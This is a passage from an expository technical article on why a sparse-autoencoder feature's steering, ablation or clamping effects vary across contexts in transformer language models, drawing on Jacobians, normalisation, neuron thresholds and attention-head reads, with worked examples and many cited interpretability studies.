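# Why one sparse-autoencoder feature can have different effects in different contexts

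## What is a dictionary feature, and what counts as its effect?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can recognise. It rebuilds each internal state of the language model as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large fixed dictionary. Many features have a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code", which people or other language models write based on the text that activates the feature. Researchers also add a feature's direction to the internal state, or remove it, while the language model runs, and record how the output changes.

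A feature's direction is fixed, but its effect on the output can vary with context. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responds to bugs in code. They forced this feature to a large negative value while the model read a Python session with a misspelled variable, and the model gave the output that correct code would have produced. When they added another Python input marker to the end of the prompt and repeated the intervention, the model rewrote the function with the spelling fixed.

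### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The residual stream at any layer therefore equals the token's initial embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

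Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a weight for its own position and every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of transformed residual streams from those positions, and adds the sum to the residual stream at its own position. The weights also depend on the residual streams, so changing one can alter both what a head copies and where it copies from. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons compares the residual stream with a fixed set of input weights, passes the resulting number through a nonlinear function, and adds an output vector scaled by the result. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes those input weights as pattern detectors. Any later component whose input weights respond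 to a given direction is a reader of that direction.

After the last layer, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its overall size and multiplies by the output matrix. In the version that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write out, this gives

logits = (h_final / σ) G W_U

where σ is the root-mean-square size of h_final, G holds learned scaling factors and W_U is the output matrix. A logit is the model's score for one possible next token. A last function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities.

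### The sparse autoencoder

Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for explanation. The superposition hypothesis, a popular explanation for this, is that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving the concepts overlapping directions. SAEs are an attempt to recover those directions.

An SAE works at one site in the model, for instance the residual stream after a middle layer. Its encoder takes the activation h at that site, multiplies it by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies a function f that sets most of the results to zero:

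z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

The number zᵢ is the activation of feature i on this token. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the active features:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, and b is a constant. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ while penalising feature activity, so that few features are active at once. The reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, can be large. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

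A feature has two vectors. Its encoder weights determine when it is active, and its decoder direction determines what it contributes to the rebuilt activation. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) calls the encoder's role "detective" and the decoder's generative. A feature's label usually comes from the texts on which the encoder makes it fire, but an intervention uses the decoder direction. The training objective does not take into account what later layers do with that direction.

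### Three ways to change a feature

Steering adds a chosen multiple α of the decoder direction:

h′ = h + αd

Ablation removes the feature's current contribution:

h′ = h − zd

Clamping sets the feature's activation to a fixed value c, whatever it was before. Jørgensen and Hansen follow the usual recipe: compute the error e, replace z with c, decode, and add e back. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, which leaves

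h′ = h + (c − z)d

Ablation is thus clamping to zero. By the same formula, clamping differs from steering because the size and even the sign of a clamping edit depend on how active the feature already was. For example, clamping a feature to a given value makes a different edit on a prompt where its activation is 8 than on one where it is silent.

| Intervention | Change where z = 8 | Change where z = 0 |
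|---|---|---|
| Steering with α = 5 | +5d | +5d |
| Ablation | −8d | none |
| Clamping to c = 5 | −3d | +5d |

Clamping to 5 suppresses the feature on the first prompt and amplifies it on the second. If the output then moves in opposite directions, the model may still have responded to d in the same way both times. Duan (2026) chose additive steering to avoid these sign flips in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. The problem is smaller at extreme clamp values. Templeton and colleagues often clamped to several times a feature's maximum observed activation. Clamping to ten times the maximum adds between nine and ten times the maximum on any ordinary prompt, which is nearly the same as additive steering.

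Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, make the same distinction formally, treating steering as a fixed edit and ablation as one that varies with the prompt. They also consider mean-ablation, which replaces z with a reference average and so, like any clamp to a moderate value, can raise or lower z.

Even two ablations of the same feature may start from different vectors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) run the model from the reconstruction ĥ, then from ĥ − zd, and compare the outputs. They do this because comparing an ablated reconstruction with the original activation would mix the effect of removing the feature with the effect of losing the error term e. Guo and colleagues instead subtract zd from the original activation h, which keeps the error term. Both methods subtract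 zd, but from different vectors, and because later layers are nonlinear, the outputs may change by different amounts.

### What makes a feature active, and what it does

Hoang and colleagues recommend distinguishing what a feature detects, whether it matters causally, and how its effects vary across contexts. Each requires its own evidence. Researchers can learn what makes a feature active by reading the texts on which z is high, and this evidence can be very good. When Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well such texts matched the labels of a few selected features, the texts with the strongest activations nearly always did. But these texts are evidence only about the inputs that activate a feature, and testing whether the feature matters to the output requires an intervention.

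A feature whose activation varies closely with the model's answers can have little effect on them, as Guo and colleagues show with a small example. The open model Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method that ranks features by how their activations vary with the model's answers put one feature first and another 23rd. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large. Guo and colleagues picked this case afterwards as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how common such mismatches are. Their aggregate result is better evidence. On held-out prompts, sets of features they chose by estimating the intervention's effect from the model's gradients changed the output more than sets they chose by correlation.

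To find out whether a feature does the same thing each time, one has to repeat the intervention across prompts and compare the results. A single successful intervention or a large average effect is not enough. Duan compares logit effects, the vectors of changes in all the logits that one intervention causes in one context. Effect stability is the average cosine similarity between each context's logit effect and the mean logit effect. A score of 1 means the effects all point in the same direction, even if some are larger than others. A feature could pass the other two tests and still have low effect stability, for example if it raises the logit for "France" after one prompt and "Japan" after another.

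### What an effect depends on

These comparisons need a definition of an effect that leaves nothing implicit. For steering, it is

effect(d, α, ℓ, t, x, m) = m(model on prompt x, with αd added at layer ℓ and position t) − m(model on prompt x)

where m is whatever the experimenter measures about the output. For ablation and clamping the same expression applies with −z or c − z in place of α, which makes the strength itself depend on the prompt. The prompt and the token position together are the context.

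Published experiments differ on almost every one of these arguments, including position. Duan steers only at the final token of each context. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp at every token, including the marker that begins the text. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes adding the direction at every prompt position and at every token the model generates, so the edit applies at many more positions and its consequences can accumulate.

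Steering strength also varies between papers. Duan uses α = 1 and leaves the decoder direction as the SAE supplies it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* first scales the direction to unit length, then uses coefficients in the hundreds and thousands. In a Qwen model, the activation vectors averaged about 1,577 in length over the prompt and about 840 over the completion, so a coefficient of 1,000 is smaller than a typical prompt activation but larger than a typical completion activation. The value of α alone is therefore a poor guide to how strong an intervention is.

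Whether an effect seems to vary can depend on the choice of m. Raising one token's logit by 1, with the others fixed, lifts its probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.99 only to 0.996. The effect is the same in both cases when measured in logits, but negligible in the second when measured in probabilities. Similarly, in the Python example, printing the right answer and rewriting the function both fit the description "acts as if the bug should not be there", so the effect stayed the same by that description even though the next token changed.

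### Direct and total effects

An edit to the residual stream can change the logits directly, by passing unchanged along the stream to the output matrix, or indirectly, by changing what later heads and neurons compute. The total effect includes both routes. The direct effect is what remains when we hold all later components at their values from the unmodified run. McGrath and colleagues define both effects for a given context u, so the prompt is part of each definition.

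For a feature that one steers at the final position, the direct effect follows from the formula for the logits. With the normalisation factor σ also held at its original value,

direct effect = α d G W_U / σ

Only σ on the right-hand side depends on the prompt, so the direct effect on the logits has the same direction in every context and varies only in size. Many tools for interpreting features use this calculation, multiplying d by the output matrix to list the tokens the feature promotes. A change at an earlier position has no direct effect on the next token, because only attention can carry a change from one position to another.

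The total effect has no such guarantee and can differ greatly from the direct effect. On 1,209 factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model with outputs from other prompts. When they replaced a middle layer's output, later components made up for about 70% of the lost support for the model's top answer. Some later attention layers contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally reduce support for the top answer reduced it less. The 70% figure is for whole layers and may not hold for a single SAE feature.

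The final normalisation can also make the direct effect differ from the total effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examines "entropy neurons", whose output directions have little overlap with the output matrix. They act mostly by changing the scale of the final vector, which strengthens or weakens all the logits together. For some of these neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total, while randomly chosen neurons showed no significant difference between the two.

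### The assumption of one predictable push

Most practical work with features assumes that each labelled feature has one predictable effect. This assumption comes from the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction, so projecting the activation onto that direction measures the concept, and adding the direction promotes it. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings but doubt that it is a universal law. Duan sums up its appeal for steering as "one feature, one direction, and an effect that can be interpreted."

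People who steer models need to know how a feature's effect varies with context, because they choose a feature once and then apply it to prompts they have never seen. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a typical use, in which adding the decoder direction of a selected feature made two models refuse unsafe requests more often across all the datasets tested. Adding a randomly chosen feature instead reduced refusals to nearly zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. But a refusal rate is an average, and a developer who wants a safeguard also needs to know which prompts the steering fails on.

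Auditors depend on the assumption even more, because they want to infer from a feature's label what the model would do in untested situations. Templeton and colleagues hope one day to support the claim, for example, that suppressing or activating certain features provides high assurance that Claude will not give helpful advice on weapons of mass destruction. Such a claim covers every prompt a user might write. Steering is a common way to check a label, but a successful check is evidence of causal influence only for the prompts, layer and strength that the auditor tried.

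In 2024 Templeton and colleagues wrote that their methods might mislead, for example if a feature's downstream effects differ from what its activation pattern suggests, though they had not seen evidence of this. Two years later Hoang and colleagues studied a much smaller open model and found that few features had a consistent effect along a single direction in the logits.

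## Why does the same change to an activation produce different outputs?

The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear, so the effect of a change to an activation depends on the activation's value before the change. The prompt determines that value.

### The Jacobian

Take one context and let F be the rest of the model, meaning the function that turns the activation h at the edited layer and position into logits. The activations at all other positions are part of F, so a new prompt changes F as well as h. The effect of steering is

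effect = F(h + αd) − F(h)

and for a small push this is approximately

effect ≈ α J(h) d

J(h) is the Jacobian, a table with one row for each logit and one column for each coordinate of the activation. Each entry is the rate at which that logit changes with that coordinate at h. Multiplying the table by d adds up the rates in each row, weighted by the coordinates of d, to give one rate for each logit. These rates can differ between contexts because J(h) changes with h, even though d is fixed. Duan uses this approximation to choose statistics that might predict which features steer consistently, and notes that the stability of a feature's effect depends on whether J(h)d keeps its direction across contexts. Duan treats the approximation only as motivation and leaves the testing to experiments.

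The next term in the expansion corrects for curvature:

effect ≈ α J(h) d + ½ α² H(h)[d, d]

Here H(h)[d, d] is the rate at which J(h)d changes as the activation moves along d. Suppose that for some token J(h)d is 0.2 and H(h)[d, d] is 0.1. With α = 1, the linear and quadratic terms are 0.2 and 0.05, so the linear estimate is fairly good. With α = 10, they are 2 and 5, so the linear estimate is useless, and the expansion may be too. Curvature also matters for weak pushes if J(h)d is close to zero, because the linear term is then very small.

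Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, bound the error of the linear estimate for a single layer by ½L‖δ‖². Here δ is the displacement of the activation, and L is a constant that reflects how fast the layer's Jacobian changes. They estimated L from runs of Gemma-2-2B, then measured the steering errors, which stayed within the bound at every layer. They steered along differences between average activations, not SAE features, but the algebra is the same for any direction.

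Within one context, the Jacobian computed at one point can remain usable at nearby points. The steering method in *FishBack* (2026) moves an activation in 30 steps and computes the Jacobian only at the start. Recomputing it at every step took about 30 times as much computation and gave less accurate results, because the noise in each new estimate outweighed the error from reusing the old one. But those steps are close together on one path, and activations from two unrelated prompts may be much farther apart.

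For a push of any size, the exact effect is the sum of the local responses along the way:

effect = ∫₀^α J(h + sd) d ds

Adding αd to an activation h has the same effect in every context if J(h)d is the same in every context and at every activation that occurs, including those between h and h + αd. The effect is then exactly αJ(h)d. Conversely, if the effect is the same in all contexts at every strength α, however small, then J(h)d is the same in all of them. This follows from dividing the effect by α and letting α approach zero.

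The condition applies only to the product J(h)d, so it can hold even if the Jacobian's effect on other directions varies between contexts. For small pushes, an effect stability of 1 requires only that J(h)d keep the same direction; its length can vary. A purely linear network would meet the full condition for every feature. A transformer may not, because attention, normalisation and MLP neurons all respond at rates that depend on their current inputs. Attention needs separate treatment because it has distinct query, key and value paths, while normalisation and neurons are simpler.

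### Normalisation

In most current models, each attention block and each MLP reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. The usual operation is RMSNorm, the same division by root-mean-square size that comes before the output matrix. For a vector x with D coordinates and length ‖x‖,

N(x) = √D x / ‖x‖

Models then multiply each coordinate by a learned constant, which is the same in every context and can be left out here.

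Now add αd to x. The numerator changes at the rate d. The length changes at the rate x̂·d, where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. The quotient rule then gives

N(x + αd) − N(x) ≈ α (√D / ‖x‖) [d − (x̂·d) x̂]

For activations that point the same way, the bracket is identical, so the factor √D/‖x‖ makes the response inversely proportional to the activation's length. For example, let D = 100 and α = 1, and let d be a unit vector perpendicular to x. The normalised vector moves by about 1 along d when ‖x‖ is 10, but by about 0.25 when ‖x‖ is 40. The residual stream moves by the same amount in both cases, but every component that reads it after normalisation receives a quarter of the change in the second case.

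Differences of this kind are common within a single text. In the Qwen model mentioned earlier, activations were on average nearly twice as long over the prompt as over the completion, so this factor alone would nearly double the response to a small push at a typical completion token compared with a typical prompt token. Some tokens are far more extreme. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) uses the same derivative to train models, and caps it because the marker that begins the text has an unusually small vector at certain layers of the OLMo-2 models. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that a very large activation at a token reduces the training signal that passes back through it. A steering push passes forward through the same sensitivities, so a push at such a token also has little effect on whatever reads the normalised vector.

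The bracket removes the part of the push that lies along the activation. A push exactly along x makes x longer without turning it, and dividing by the new length cancels the change. *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) calls RMSNorm a "radial filter" for this reason. The length of the remaining part depends on the angle between d and x. If d has length 1 and x̂·d is 0.5, the remaining part has length 0.87, and if x̂·d is 0.9, it has length 0.44. Its direction also varies with context, because it equals d minus a multiple of x̂, and x̂ depends on the prompt.

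One consequence is that, other things being equal, adding a given amount of a feature has less effect when the feature already dominates the activation than when it is inactive. An active feature has already contributed zd to the activation x, and raising z makes x point more nearly along d.

LayerNorm, an older operation that some models still use, subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling. *Transforming Rank* (2026) explains that this subtraction removes one further direction, which is the same for every activation. The subtraction can therefore weaken a feature's effect, but cannot by itself make the effect differ between contexts. Gemma 3 and OLMo-2 have an additional source of variation because they also normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. A change in that output then has less effect where the MLP was already producing a large vector.

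By the same analysis, a push is small when it is much shorter than the activation. The error in the linear estimate of the normalised vector, relative to the estimate itself, is roughly the length of the push divided by the length of the activation. A push longer than the activation is well outside the range where the derivative gives a good estimate, so it needs separate treatment.

### Neurons with thresholds

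An MLP neuron computes a weighted sum u = w·x + b from the normalised vector x. The simplest nonlinear function it can then apply is the ReLU, which returns u if u is positive and zero otherwise. A push along d therefore changes the neuron's output at the rate w·d while u is positive, and at a rate of zero while u is negative.

The following table shows three ReLU neurons that all receive the same push, which raises u by 1.

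| u before | Output before | Output after | Change | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron at −3 does not respond, the neuron at 0.5 responds in full, and the neuron at −0.4 starts responding partway through the push, when it crosses its threshold. For that last neuron, adding a second-order term does not improve the estimate, because every derivative of the ReLU is zero below zero, so only the sum along the path gives the right answer.

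The rest of the activation determines the value of u before the push. For instance, a neuron may cross its threshold only when two pieces of information are both present. Adding a feature that supplies one of them then changes the output only where the prompt has supplied the other.

Many current models use smooth, gated neurons in place of ReLUs. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate g and a value v, and returns φ(g)·v, where φ is a smooth relative of the ReLU. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) works out the first-order response of such neurons to a change δ in their input:

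change in output ≈ φ′(g) v (w_g·δ) + φ(g) (w_v·δ)

Here w_g and w_v are the weights that produce g and v. The current input determines both multipliers, φ′(g)v and φ(g), and the first can be negative. Suppose φ(g) = g·sigmoid(g), a common choice, and g = 2. A push that raises g by 0.1 without changing v then raises the neuron's output by about 0.33 if v is 3, and lowers it by the same amount if v is −3. Context can therefore reverse a gated neuron's response, not just switch it on or off as it does with a ReLU neuron.

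### Two neurons and one direction

Even in a model with two coordinates and two neurons, one direction can promote different tokens in different contexts. Let the activation be (x1, x2) and the feature's direction be d = (1, 0). One neuron computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and adds 2 to the logit of token A for each unit of its output. The other computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and adds 1 to the logit of token B for each unit of its output. The model has no normalisation and no direct path from the activation to the output.

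Adding d to the activation (0, 0) moves it to (1, 0). The A neuron's input rises from −1 to 0, so its output stays at zero. The B neuron's input rises from 0 to 1, and so does its output. The logit of B goes up by 1 and the logit of A does not change.

If the activation instead starts at (0, 1), adding d gives (1, 1). The A neuron's input rises from 0 to 1, which adds 2 to the logit of A. The B neuron's input rises from −1 to 0, but its output stays at zero.

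| Start | After adding d | A neuron's output | B neuron's output | Effect on (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | (0, +1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | (+2, 0) |
| Average | | | | (+1, +0.5) |

The two contexts differ only in x2, which represents whatever else the prompt has put into the activation and which adding d does not change. Testing the feature only at (0, 0) would suggest that it promotes B, and testing it only at (0, 1) would suggest that it promotes A. Averaging over both contexts would suggest that it promotes A and, half as strongly, B, but it has that combined effect in neither context.

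The effect of subtracting d also doesn't predict the effect of adding it. At both starting points, subtracting d moves the two neurons to or further below their thresholds, so the output stays the same instead of changing in the opposite direction. Summary scores can hide how much the effects of adding d differ between the two contexts. The effects (0, 1) and (2, 0) are at right angles, but their cosine similarities with the mean effect are 0.45 and 0.89, which average to an effect stability of 0.67.

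The problem with averages also arises for Jacobians in real models. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, observe that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians averaged. Their example is a set of matrices that each stretch a few randomly chosen directions strongly and the rest hardly at all, with a new random choice for each matrix. The average of many such matrices stretches every direction by about the same amount.

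Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They used 96 prompts from 16 datasets, including news, poems, recipes, Python code and Wikipedia pages in six languages. Each Jacobian is a matrix describing how the last layer's activation at one position responds to the middle layer's activation at the previous position. In all four models, the average Jacobian stretched its main directions by visibly different amounts than the individual Jacobians did.

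They define context coherence, a measure of how consistently a model processes a single direction, as the length of the average response divided by the average length of the responses. It is 1 if the response points the same way in every context and 0 if the responses cancel. For the logits in the two-neuron example, the ratio is 1.12 / 1.5, or about 0.75. Context can lower coherence. In one of their examples, the prompt contains "today is opposite day", and the model then has to take that rule into account when processing every feature.

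### The direct path to the output

The two-neuron example leaves out the path that varies least, the direct one, on which the push arrives at the last layer unchanged. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the final activation of a steered model as

h_final(α) = h + αd + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add. Steering therefore changes the final activation by αd + R(α) − R(0). The term αd is the same in every context, and all the variation before the final normalisation comes from R(α) − R(0).

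The Jacobian shows how quickly the varying part can multiply. To first order, each later layer turns an incoming change c into c + Ac, where A is the layer's own context-dependent response. With three layers to go, and ignoring routes through other positions, the result is

d + A₁d + A₂d + A₃d + A₂A₁d + A₃A₁d + A₃A₂d + A₃A₂A₁d

Only d is independent of context. Hoang and colleagues similarly note that, in ablation, the decoder direction determines the immediate change in the reconstruction but not how that change spreads through later attention, MLPs and normalisation. The matrices that Ostrow and colleagues compared connect one position to the next, so they contain no direct path and do not measure how much one would reduce variation in the total effect of a push at the final position.

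The final normalisation still acts on the direct path. In the earlier formula for the direct effect, σ stayed at its value from the unmodified run. If σ is free to respond to the push, the derivative of RMSNorm adds a correction. Writing x for the final activation,

change in logits ≈ α d G W_U / σ − α (x̂·d / ‖x‖) × (current logits)

The first term is the earlier direct effect, which keeps its direction across prompts. The subtracted term is a fraction of the existing logits, so its direction depends on the prompt. For instance, if ‖x‖ is 100, α is 10, d has length 1 and x̂·d is 0.3, the correction reduces every logit by 3%, so a logit of 20 falls by 0.6 and a logit of 5 falls by 0.15. This correction is usually modest, but it makes up most of the effect when d barely overlaps with the output matrix. That fits the entropy neurons described earlier, which act mainly by scaling all the logits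 together.

### How specific are these sensitivities to one input?

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, gives unusually exact evidence that the multipliers inside a language model are specific to each input. Normalisation, gated neurons and attention can each be written as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by that same input. For normalisation, the matrix divides by the current size of the vector. Golden runs the model on a text, freezes every such matrix at its value for that text, and combines them into a single matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The method worked for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally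 Linear Mappings* (2025), also applies it to a compressed Llama model with 70 billion.

The linear description is exact only for the text that produced it. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, similar inputs can share one linear map as long as no neuron crosses its threshold. Golden finds no such shared regions in transformers. The matrices must be recomputed for every sequence, and Golden expects them to be very different even for inputs close to the original.

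This is strong evidence that the multipliers depend on the input, but weaker evidence about steering, because Golden's frozen matrices describe how the model arrived at its output, not how the output would change, which is what the Jacobian J(h) describes. For normalisation, the frozen matrix applied to the activation x returns the normalised vector, but the true derivative applied to x returns zero, because rescaling x doesn't change the normalised vector. Some content does seem to carry over between inputs. In three pilot examples, Golden took the map computed for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer, applied it to an unrelated sentence, and got a continuation about the Golden Gate Bridge each time.

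Work on Anthropic's Claude models also suggests that the effect of a change has a shared part and a context-specific part. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that dispose a model to produce a particular word. They chose not to use the Jacobian from a single prompt because it mixes the model's general disposition with how the concept is used in that context. Averaging Jacobians over a thousand prompts and many positions gave them a matrix that turns intermediate activations into readable lists of words, which would hardly be possible if nothing were shared between contexts. But averaging favours directions with consistent effects, as Ostrow and colleagues show mathematically, so the success of the averaged matrix does not mean that a typical SAE feature behaves this way.

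Ostrow and colleagues also found more consistency than they expected in a small experiment. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which a key determined whether the next symbol showed a hidden state or its opposite. When the key was equally likely to take either value, an ideal predictor would have a context coherence of 0, because the same symbol would support opposite conclusions depending on the key. The trained transformers' coherence was much higher. For hidden states that the key seldom or never reversed, their coherence was lower than the ideal predictor's. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards processing information the same way in every context, though a toy task is weak evidence about large models.

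The best evidence that Jacobians are similar across prompts comes from Skifstad and colleagues. They took 50 single-layer Jacobians for the final token at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared the output directions these matrices amplify most. For prompts about unrelated concepts, similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 reached about 0.8 in early and late layers, but was lower in the middle. Even for prompts about the same concept, it was only around 0.5 in the middle layers. The SAEs that Hoang and colleagues studied are at layer 12 of the same model, near the middle. A change to the activation there also passes through every remaining layer, whereas each Jacobian covers only one. The score also compares only the directions each layer amplifies most, which may not include the response to a given feature.

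Skifstad and colleagues used this similarity to compute the Jacobians once and steer every prompt with them. This cut the share of toxic continuations from Gemma-2-2B from 4.16% to 0.18%. However, their method adjusts the vector it adds at each layer according to how far the current activation is from a target, so it can correct some of the errors that adding a fixed αd would not.

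## How do different heads and neurons use the same direction?

When an intervention adds αd, a multiple of the direction d, to the residual stream at one position, every later attention head, every later neuron and the output layer can respond to it, each through its own weights. The output layer responds in nearly the same way in every prompt, but an attention head's response also depends on the other tokens. Two of these components can push the same logit in opposite directions.

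### Three reads by one attention head

An attention head multiplies the normalised residual stream x at each position by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. The score that position i gives to position j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j:

s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √n

Here n is the number of coordinates in a query, and j is i or an earlier position. A softmax turns the scores for position i into attention weights a_ij, which add up to 1. The head uses these weights to sum the values, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at i.

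Suppose an intervention adds αd at position t. If we ignore normalisation, the head can respond in three ways.

| Read | What changes | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The score that t gives to each position j | α (W_Q d) · (W_K x_j) / √n |
| Key | The score that each later position i gives to t | α (W_Q x_i) · (W_K d) / √n |
| Value | The head's output at t and at each later position i | α a_it W_O W_V d |

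Where position t attends to itself, the push enters both the query and the key, which adds a further term proportional to α².

The direction changes where position t gets its information when it is part of a head's query. The vector W_Q d is the same in every prompt, but its effect depends on the keys of the other tokens. Suppose adding the direction raises the score of any earlier position that holds a person's name by 2. If the head was dividing its attention equally between a name and another word, the name's share rises from 0.50 to 0.88. If both words are names, both scores rise by 2 and the attention doesn't change, because a softmax depends only on differences between scores. When the attention moves to a name, the head copies that name, so adding the same direction can promote "Sally" after one prompt and "Omar" after another.

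When the direction contributes to the key at position t, it changes how much later positions attend to t. The size of the change depends on each later position's query. A position that attends more to t receives more of everything the head copies from t, including content unrelated to the feature.

Of the three reads, the value read varies least with context. With the attention weights held fixed, the head always adds a multiple of the same vector, W_O W_V d. Context changes only the size of the multiple and cannot reverse its sign, because attention weights are never negative.

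Many models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on token position, so the direction's effect through either one also varies with the distance between the two tokens.

Neurons and the output layer use the direction more simply than attention heads do. A push changes a neuron's weighted sum by α w·d in every context (again ignoring normalisation), although the neuron's output may not change correspondingly. The push's direct effect is its effect through the output layer alone.

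### How many components can read a direction?

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, estimated which components can read which others from the weights alone. If a component writes to the residual stream through a matrix W and another reads it through a matrix R, their coupling is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For two neurons this is the absolute cosine between one's output vector and the other's input weights. If the two components had random orientations, C² would average exactly 1/D, where D is the width of the residual stream.

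Wang computed the coupling for seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. Before training, the coupling between almost all pairs of attention heads was close to chance. After training, 70% to 89% of pairs, depending on the model, were more than two standard deviations from chance. Many were below it, so one head writes in directions the other barely reads. Training seems to make some readers less sensitive to a direction and others more sensitive. The readers are also spread through the model. Among the strongest connections between heads in GPT-2 small, the median distance from writer to reader was five of the twelve layers.

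The formula would work equally well if the writer were an SAE feature's decoder direction, but Wang leaves that to future work. The map shows only which connections the weights allow, and the model may use few of them on a given prompt.

Several other studies describe the same selectivity within a head. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats each head as a set of channels, where information passes between two tokens only when they jointly match a pair of query and key directions and a value direction, all with large enough weights. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) finds that the queries of some late heads align with directions that point to an answer, and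 that the values of late heads align with directions that hold the answer.

Several attention heads may read a direction together, and a single head may do more than one task. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's query and key matrices into learned parts and finds none that is confined to a single head, though it treats this as only weak evidence that the computation spans several heads. Ferrando and colleagues report an analysis of GPT-2 small in which only about 10% of heads did just one task. If a head does several tasks, a direction it reads may contribute to different tasks in different prompts.

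### The prompt determines which reads matter

If an activation is a sum of features, an attention score is a sum over pairs of features. Leaving out biases and reconstruction error,

s_ij = sum over features p at i and r at j of z_p z_r (W_Q d_p) · (W_K d_r) / √n

Each term is a product, so a query-side feature contributes nothing through a given key feature unless that key feature is active at the other position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used this sum in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* to explain individual predictions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

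In one of their examples, the same query features have opposite effects. The model answers yes when asked whether 18+5=23 and no when asked whether 18+6=23. In both prompts, features for "numbers separated by an interval of 5" are active at the later position. The heads that Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attend to the second number when it fits the rest of the sum, and the discordance heads attend to it when it does not. The interval features raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads when paired with "5", and did the reverse when paired with "6".

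The model uses the same heads to check whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues raised a "red" feature and lowered a "yellow" one only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed from yes to no.

Kamath and colleagues also tested how attention heads use features through their keys, which help determine where the heads attend. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". They removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at the word "Sally" from the keys of certain heads and left the values unchanged. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead. The heads therefore needed those features in their keys to attend to "Sally", whatever the features contribute through the values.

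These are case studies of single prompts, so they show how a feature's effect can depend on another token but not how often it does. The method also explains each attention score separately, while the attention weights depend on how the scores at different positions compare.

### Copy suppression

The best-understood case of two components using the same direction differently comes from GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7, which is head 7 in layer 10. The directions in this case are the columns of the output matrix, not SAE features, and each column raises the logit of one token.

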